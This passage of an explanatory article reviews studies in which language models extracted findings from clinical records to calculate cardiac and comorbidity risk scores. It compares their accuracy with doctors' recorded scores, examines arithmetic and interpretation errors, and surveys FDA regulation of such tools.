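Roeschl and colleagues tested a pipeline on discharge letters at a Berlin heart centre and compared its results with the scores the patients' own doctors had recorded. Such letters can run to several pages, repeat findings from years ago and omit findings needed to calculate a score.

### Four ways of scoring the same patients

The retrospective study, published in July 2026, covers two groups of patients. The first is 179 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, who had a catheter ablation between January 2020 and July 2023 to scar the heart tissue causing it. They needed a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score for stroke risk and a HAS-BLED score for bleeding risk. The second is 76 people with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the aortic valve, whom a team of heart specialists assessed in 2022. They needed a EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk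 of dying from heart surgery.

For the ablation patients, the models read the letter written after the procedure. For the valve patients, they read one long document made up of the two latest discharge letters and the reports on three heart examinations.

Two cardiologists worked out the reference values without seeing the treating doctors' scores, and a third settled their disagreements. They used the latest value when a record had several and assumed that missing laboratory results were normal.

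The researchers compared four sets of scores with this reference:

- **Treating doctors:** These scores came from discharge letters and heart team records. The researchers deleted them from the documents before any model read them.
- **Unaided model:** The model received the whole document in one prompt, which told it to follow the score's original publication. It returned the components and the total.
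- **Retrieval:** The model answered a short question about each component, with the help of passages from publications and guidelines. Code then computed the score.
- **Pipeline:** The model again answered a question about each component, but with detailed instructions written by experts. Code then computed the score.

They ran the last three methods on six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

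### Agreement and error

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers calculated alpha for categories that matter for treatment: below 2 or at least 2 for CHA₂DS₂-VASc, below 3 or at least 3 for HAS-BLED, and below 4%, 4% to 8% or above 8% for EuroSCORE II. Alpha can be low even when most answers match. Suppose the reference and a method each put 90 of 100 patients above a cut-off but disagree on ten. Chance alone would produce about 18 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 10/18, or 0.44.

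The other measure is the root mean squared error, which uses the scores themselves:

error = √(average of (calculated score − reference score)²)

Squaring gives large errors more weight. If the results for ten patients are each off by 1, the root mean squared error is 1. If nine are right and one is off by 10, it is 3.2.

| Method | Who does the calculation | Agreement (α) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
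| Treating doctors | Doctor | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Unaided model | Model | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Retrieval | Code | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Pipeline | Code | 0.78 | 0.89 |

These figures are averages over the three scores, and the models' figures are also averaged over all six models. The error column mixes points with percentage points, so it doesn't show the typical error on any one score. Many unaided models matched or beat the doctors on the two point scores, so most of the average error of 5.81 must come from EuroSCORE II.

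The pipeline's lead on the scores that doctors regularly record is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because HAS-BLED lowers the doctors' average. Their alpha for HAS-BLED was −0.06, slightly worse than chance, but they had recorded that score for only 20.1% of the ablation patients, or about 36 people. Their average for the other two scores is about 0.50.

### Why the models failed at EuroSCORE II

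The unaided models identified the components of EuroSCORE II about as accurately as those of CHA₂DS₂-VASc (91.9% and 91.7% correct), but their final results were much worse for EuroSCORE II. This suggests that errors in the calculation caused the difference.

Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012), in *EuroSCORE II*, fitted the formula to data from 154 hospitals in 43 countries. It has 18 risk factors:

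s = −5.324537 + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₈x₁₈

risk = e^s / (1 + e^s)

Each x describes a finding, and each β is its coefficient. Take an 80-year-old woman who needs a new aortic valve, gets breathless on light exertion and has a creatinine clearance of 45 mL/min:

| Finding | Contribution to s |
|---|---|
| Constant | −5.325 |
| Age: (80 − 59) × 0.0285 | 0.599 |
| Female sex | 0.220 |
| Breathless on light exertion | 0.296 |
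| Creatinine clearance of 50 or less | 0.859 |
| One major procedure other than a bypass | 0.006 |
| Total | −3.345 |

Her risk is e^−3.345 / (1 + e^−3.345), or 3.4%. A model without code has to reproduce the coefficients to several decimal places, add them up and calculate an exponential, whereas CHA₂DS₂-VASc only requires adding ones and twos.

This helps explain the mismatch that Roeschl and colleagues found when they recomputed the totals from the models' own components. For five of the six models, at most 15.8% of the EuroSCORE II totals matched the recomputed ones, whereas more than 97% of the CHA₂DS₂-VASc totals matched for every model. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better on EuroSCORE II, but a sizeable share of its totals still didn't match. Most models overestimated the risk.

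The researchers attribute the mismatch to weak arithmetic. But they recomputed the totals with the published coefficients, so a model that misremembered a coefficient would fail the check even if it added correctly. Matching a percentage exactly is also harder than matching a small whole number, although the errors were too large for rounding to be the main problem.

Either way, a doctor could find every component correct and reasonably trust a wrong total. Calculating the total in code would prevent this. The SCORE2 study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, which used invented notes, also found wrong results from correct inputs.

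### The same code with different instructions

Agreement was 0.39 with retrieval and 0.78 with the pipeline. Both left the calculation to code, so the difference must come from the values the models extracted.

HAS-BLED gives a point for high blood pressure only if systolic pressure is above 160 mmHg. CHA₂DS₂-VASc also gives the point to a patient whose high blood pressure is well treated, so a model that relies on the everyday meaning of "hypertension" gives such a patient the point in both scores. If the correct HAS-BLED score is 2, the extra point raises it to 3 and puts the patient in the higher risk category.

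The pipeline's instructions define each component the way the score does. The share of correct components rose from 93.0% with unaided models to 99.3% with the pipeline for HAS-BLED, from 91.7% to 97.4% for CHA₂DS₂-VASc, and from 91.9% to 95.0% for EuroSCORE II.

Retrieval also helped with the blood pressure criterion, but it made the models less accurate on some other components. Overall, models with retrieval did no better on the two point scores than the unaided models. Roeschl and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts and partly irrelevant passages hurt performance. They also argue that the literature rarely explains what experienced doctors know about reading a letter, such as how to grade a loosely described symptom.

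The averages give a rough idea of what each part contributed. Going from the unaided model to retrieval cut the error from 5.81 to 1.85 but raised agreement by only 0.07, while going from retrieval to the pipeline raised it by another 0.39. The code apparently removed the very large EuroSCORE II errors, and the expert instructions put many more patients in the right category.

This split is not exact, because retrieval also replaced the one long prompt with a separate prompt for each component. The study also didn't test expert instructions with the model doing the calculation. For the two point scores, that combination might have come close to the pipeline, since the models were already good at adding points.

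Even with expert instructions, the pipeline did worst on EuroSCORE II components that require interpretation, such as the NYHA class, which grades breathlessness and similar symptoms from I to IV. The cardiologists also agreed least on these components. If the 80-year-old woman's symptoms occur at rest (class IV) instead of on light exertion (class III), her risk rises from 3.4% to 4.4%, past the 4% boundary. Two careful readers of an ambiguous letter could therefore put her in different risk categories, even if the code calculated correctly each time.

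### Patients whose treatment might have changed

The researchers also did an exploratory analysis of how the pipeline's scores might have affected treatment. They used DeepSeek-R1 and the 142 ablation patients for whom a doctor had recorded a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score.

The pipeline correctly identified 11 patients with a score of 2 or more who should have been recommended to start anticoagulants, contrary to their doctors' assessment, and two with a score below 2 whose treatment needed review. These 13 patients are 9% of the 142. The pipeline and the doctors both missed two more patients who should have been recommended anticoagulants. In a separate check, the pipeline found four patients with documented diabetes and no prescription for a diabetes drug.

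The analysis used a threshold of 2 points for everyone, but under the newer American and European rules, any woman among the 11 with exactly 2 points has a weaker case for treatment than a man with the same score. The paper's text does not give the number of false alarms, which a hospital would need to know before showing such alerts to doctors. The study also did not test whether the changes would have prevented strokes.

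### Favourable conditions in Berlin

The Berlin result comes from one highly specialised hospital and from records that the researchers had prepared carefully. They converted scanned documents to text, compared the text with the originals and corrected by hand any errors that affected a relevant value. They also left out 14 of 90 valve patients and 3 of 182 ablation patients, because the study required digitised documents and, for the valve patients, a complete set of reports. The study therefore did not test the pipeline on the least complete records.

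Roeschl and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may also fit the writing habits of this hospital's doctors. They did not test the pipeline on records from anywhere else. A second hospital might have to rewrite part of the instructions, which takes expert time.

The comparison with doctors is the least certain part. The doctors had recorded their scores during routine work, perhaps sometimes by copying an old one, and nobody asked them to recalculate under test conditions. The pipeline did better than those recorded scores, but it might not do better than a doctor who opens MDCalc and works through the letter.

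The doctors may also have known things that were not in the records. The researchers consider this an unlikely explanation, because an undocumented risk factor would raise a score, whereas the doctors' scores were lower than the reference on average. But a doctor may know that an old diagnosis in the letter was wrong, which would lower the score.

### Ambiguous checkboxes in Fribourg

The hand-corrected text matters because scanning errors can mislead the models. Garin, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, processed the scanned files of 231 patients in Fribourg, Switzerland. The scanning software turned some checkboxes into "x Yes x No". All 12 models tested then reported the finding as present, even though the prompt had told them to mark absent data as missing. The models counted 208 patients with high blood pressure,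 while a manual check found 170. For abnormal blood fats, they counted 185, while the manual check found 110. In a CHA₂DS₂-VASc calculation, the blood pressure error alone would have wrongly added a point for dozens of patients.

The Fribourg study seems to contradict the Berlin one on the calculation itself. Garin and colleagues computed EuroSCORE II with code and also had language models calculate it with the full formula in the prompt. On average, the models' results were 1.42 percentage points below the heart team's scores, and the code's were 1.88 points below. The researchers conclude that the models were more accurate, perhaps because they interpret vague items such as "poor mobility" better.

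That conclusion is doubtful because the reference was the score the heart team had recorded, and in Berlin such scores often disagreed with a careful recalculation. If the code applied the official formula correctly, any difference came from its inputs or from the team's scores.

Overestimates and underestimates also cancel out in an average difference. The 95% interval for the models' average (−2.32 to −0.53) is almost twice as wide as the interval for the code's (−2.38 to −1.38), so the models' individual results varied more. The best model's mean absolute error was 5.38 percentage points, more than the patients' average EuroSCORE II of 4.35%. The paper also reports a smaller absolute error for the language model than for the code, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

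In this study, GPT-4o used the guideline text and a case summary to assign each patient a risk category, and it matched the heart team's category in 90% of patients. Agreement fell to 82% when the researchers added the EuroSCORE II value. The team considers frailty, anatomy and the patient's wishes as well as the score, so a correct score alone would not reproduce its decisions.

### Diagnosis lists in Zurich

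Arithmetic causes few errors when models calculate a simple point score from real records. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models the German-language diagnosis lists of 200 patients at an orthopaedic hospital in Zurich. The models scored each patient's other illnesses on the Charlson index and added the points themselves.

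The best model, GPT-OSS-120B with the scoring rules in its prompt, gave exactly the same score as a panel of three clinicians for 78.5% of patients. Before they reached a consensus, any two of the clinicians agreed with each other on 84% to 89%. The researchers then sorted the disagreements of the leading models by cause:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Scoring rules misapplied | 41.7% to 58.3% |
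| Diagnosis list too vague for one answer | 22.2% to 32.0% |
| Diagnosis missed or misread | 12.0% to 29.2% |
| Arithmetic | 0% to 10% |

The best model disagreed with the panel on 43 patients, and adding the points correctly would have fixed at most four of those cases. A program with a separate field for each illness could also apply the right number of points, which should prevent some of the rule errors. But it can't supply facts that the list leaves out, such as the stage or laboratory value that would show whether "renal insufficiency" is severe enough to count.

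Accuracy fell sharply in sicker patients. The two leading models were right for at least 98% of the healthiest group, but for only 34% to 56% of the sickest. A hospital that uses the index to adjust for risk would therefore get the least reliable scores for the patients who affect the adjustment most.

When the clinicians reviewed the cases where the panel and the model disagreed, they sided with the model in 16% to 33% of them, depending on the model and prompt. They knew which answers came from the model, and this may have influenced them.

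### AgentMD in the emergency department

*AgentMD* also tested its agent, which runs on GPT-4, on 698 notes from the emergency department of Yale Medicine. For this test, three doctors chose 16 common emergency calculators to use instead of the much larger library that the agent had built from PubMed. The agent then selected calculators from this set for each patient and ran them.

Doctors reviewed only the five patients with the highest calculated risk for each calculator, or 80 results in total. They judged the patient eligible for the calculator in 80.6% of their ratings and ineligible in 10.6%. When they judged the patient at least partly eligible, they rated the calculation correct 52.3% of the time, partly correct 28.5% and wrong 19.2%. They considered most of the correct or partly correct results useful.

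The paper describes this as accurate, but only about half of the calculations were fully correct. The selection also leaves out the most dangerous kind of mistake, because a patient whose risk the agent greatly underestimated would not be among the five highest, and no doctor would have looked at the result.

The HEART score and a rule for neck injuries had the lowest ratings of the calculators, and the agent made wrong assumptions about missing values in both. The agent is instructed to give a range from the best to the worst case when an input is missing, but the instruction alone did not prevent these errors. Vera Zúñiga's system calculates that range in code.

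### Checks against what happened to patients

The reviews in Berlin, Fribourg and Zurich and at Yale all compare a system with the judgment of clinicians. Only *AgentMD* also includes a check against patient outcomes. The researchers ran the agent with its full library on 9,822 hospital admission notes from MIMIC-III, an older release of the public MIMIC records. It applied 1,039 different calculators, an average of 4.6 per patient.

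For 604 calculators, the eligible patients included some who died in hospital and some who survived. The researchers ranked these patients by risk and measured the ranking with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died ranks above one who survived. For 113 of the 604 calculators, the agent's ranking was better than GPT-4's own predictions.

That is 19%, so GPT-4 did at least as well without a calculator in the other 81%. The 113 are weak evidence of an advantage because most calculators had fewer than 100 eligible patients, and with few deaths in a group, one method can easily come out ahead by chance. The researchers present the comparison as a screening exercise and say only that the calculators "might" improve predictions.

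But the comparison is not a fair test of the calculators either, because many of them predict something other than death in hospital. One of the two most frequently used calculators estimates the risk of dying within four years. The ranking also used GPT-4's ratings of the calculators' results instead of the results themselves. GPT-4 rated each result from 0 to 100 for severity, urgency and specificity, and the agent added up the three ratings. When two doctors compared 30 pairs of patients, their choices matched GPT-4's severity ratings in 68.3% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

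A correct calculation can also give a poor estimate of the patient's risk. The original EuroSCORE was replaced because it predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred in data collected by Nashef and colleagues. Their replacement, EuroSCORE II, predicted that 3.95% of a separate group of 5,553 patients would die, and 4.18% did. Nashef and colleagues warn that the newer formula may be inaccurate for people over 90, since the data included only 21 of them. Garin and colleagues cite later studies in which EuroSCORE II underestimated deaths among high-risk patients, an error that a pipeline will reproduce even if it applies the formula perfectly.

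### Prospective trials and products in use

PubMed searches up to early December 2026 found no prospective trial of an extract-and-compute system for clinical scores, though trials with no published results yet may be under way. All the hospital studies above used existing records, and none of the systems influenced the patients' care.

In a June 2026 review, Ahn argues that clinical agents should go through several kinds of trial before they influence care. In a silent trial, the system would run on current patients without showing doctors its results, to test how it handles records as they arrive, without hand correction. Workflow studies would then measure whether it saves time or adds checking, and interventional studies would test its effect on patients. *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention* (Ferreira Santos and Dores, 2026) likewise calls for prospective assessment in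 real clinical work, partly to find out how often doctors accept a wrong answer without checking.

Companies are already releasing such tools without waiting for these trials. Doximity's *Ask* (2026) announced in June that clinicians can run medical calculators inside the company's chat tool. They can ask which score applies, then enter the values and get the result. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. Because clinicians enter the values themselves, the tool does not have to find them in the patient record, which was the step that caused the most trouble in the hospital studies.

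### The American regulator's position

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance of 29 January, software must meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
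3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

A system that reads a blood pressure from a letter could meet the first condition, but one that takes its own measurements from an ECG trace could not. Fixed code makes the fourth condition easier to meet because the software can show the formula, the inputs and the points.

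The FDA has become more lenient about risk scores. Its 2022 guidance stated that the exemption did not cover software that produces a risk score or probability, according to the law firm McDermott in *FDA loosens the reins*. The 2026 revision drops this statement and gives risk-score software as an example of what is eligible for "enforcement discretion", meaning the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The inputs must have an established relevance to the recommendation. Software that makes urgent predictions can remain a regulated device. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, quotes the FDA's example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours.

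In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes a framework based on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A pipeline that shows a doctor a stroke score would rank low on independence, while an agent that chose the calculator, computed a dose and drafted the prescription would rank higher on both scales.

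The agency is also considering whether some devices should have to prove their competence in the clinical tasks they are meant for, as PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports. Patients, health care providers and manufacturers sent in hundreds of comments on the paper, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*
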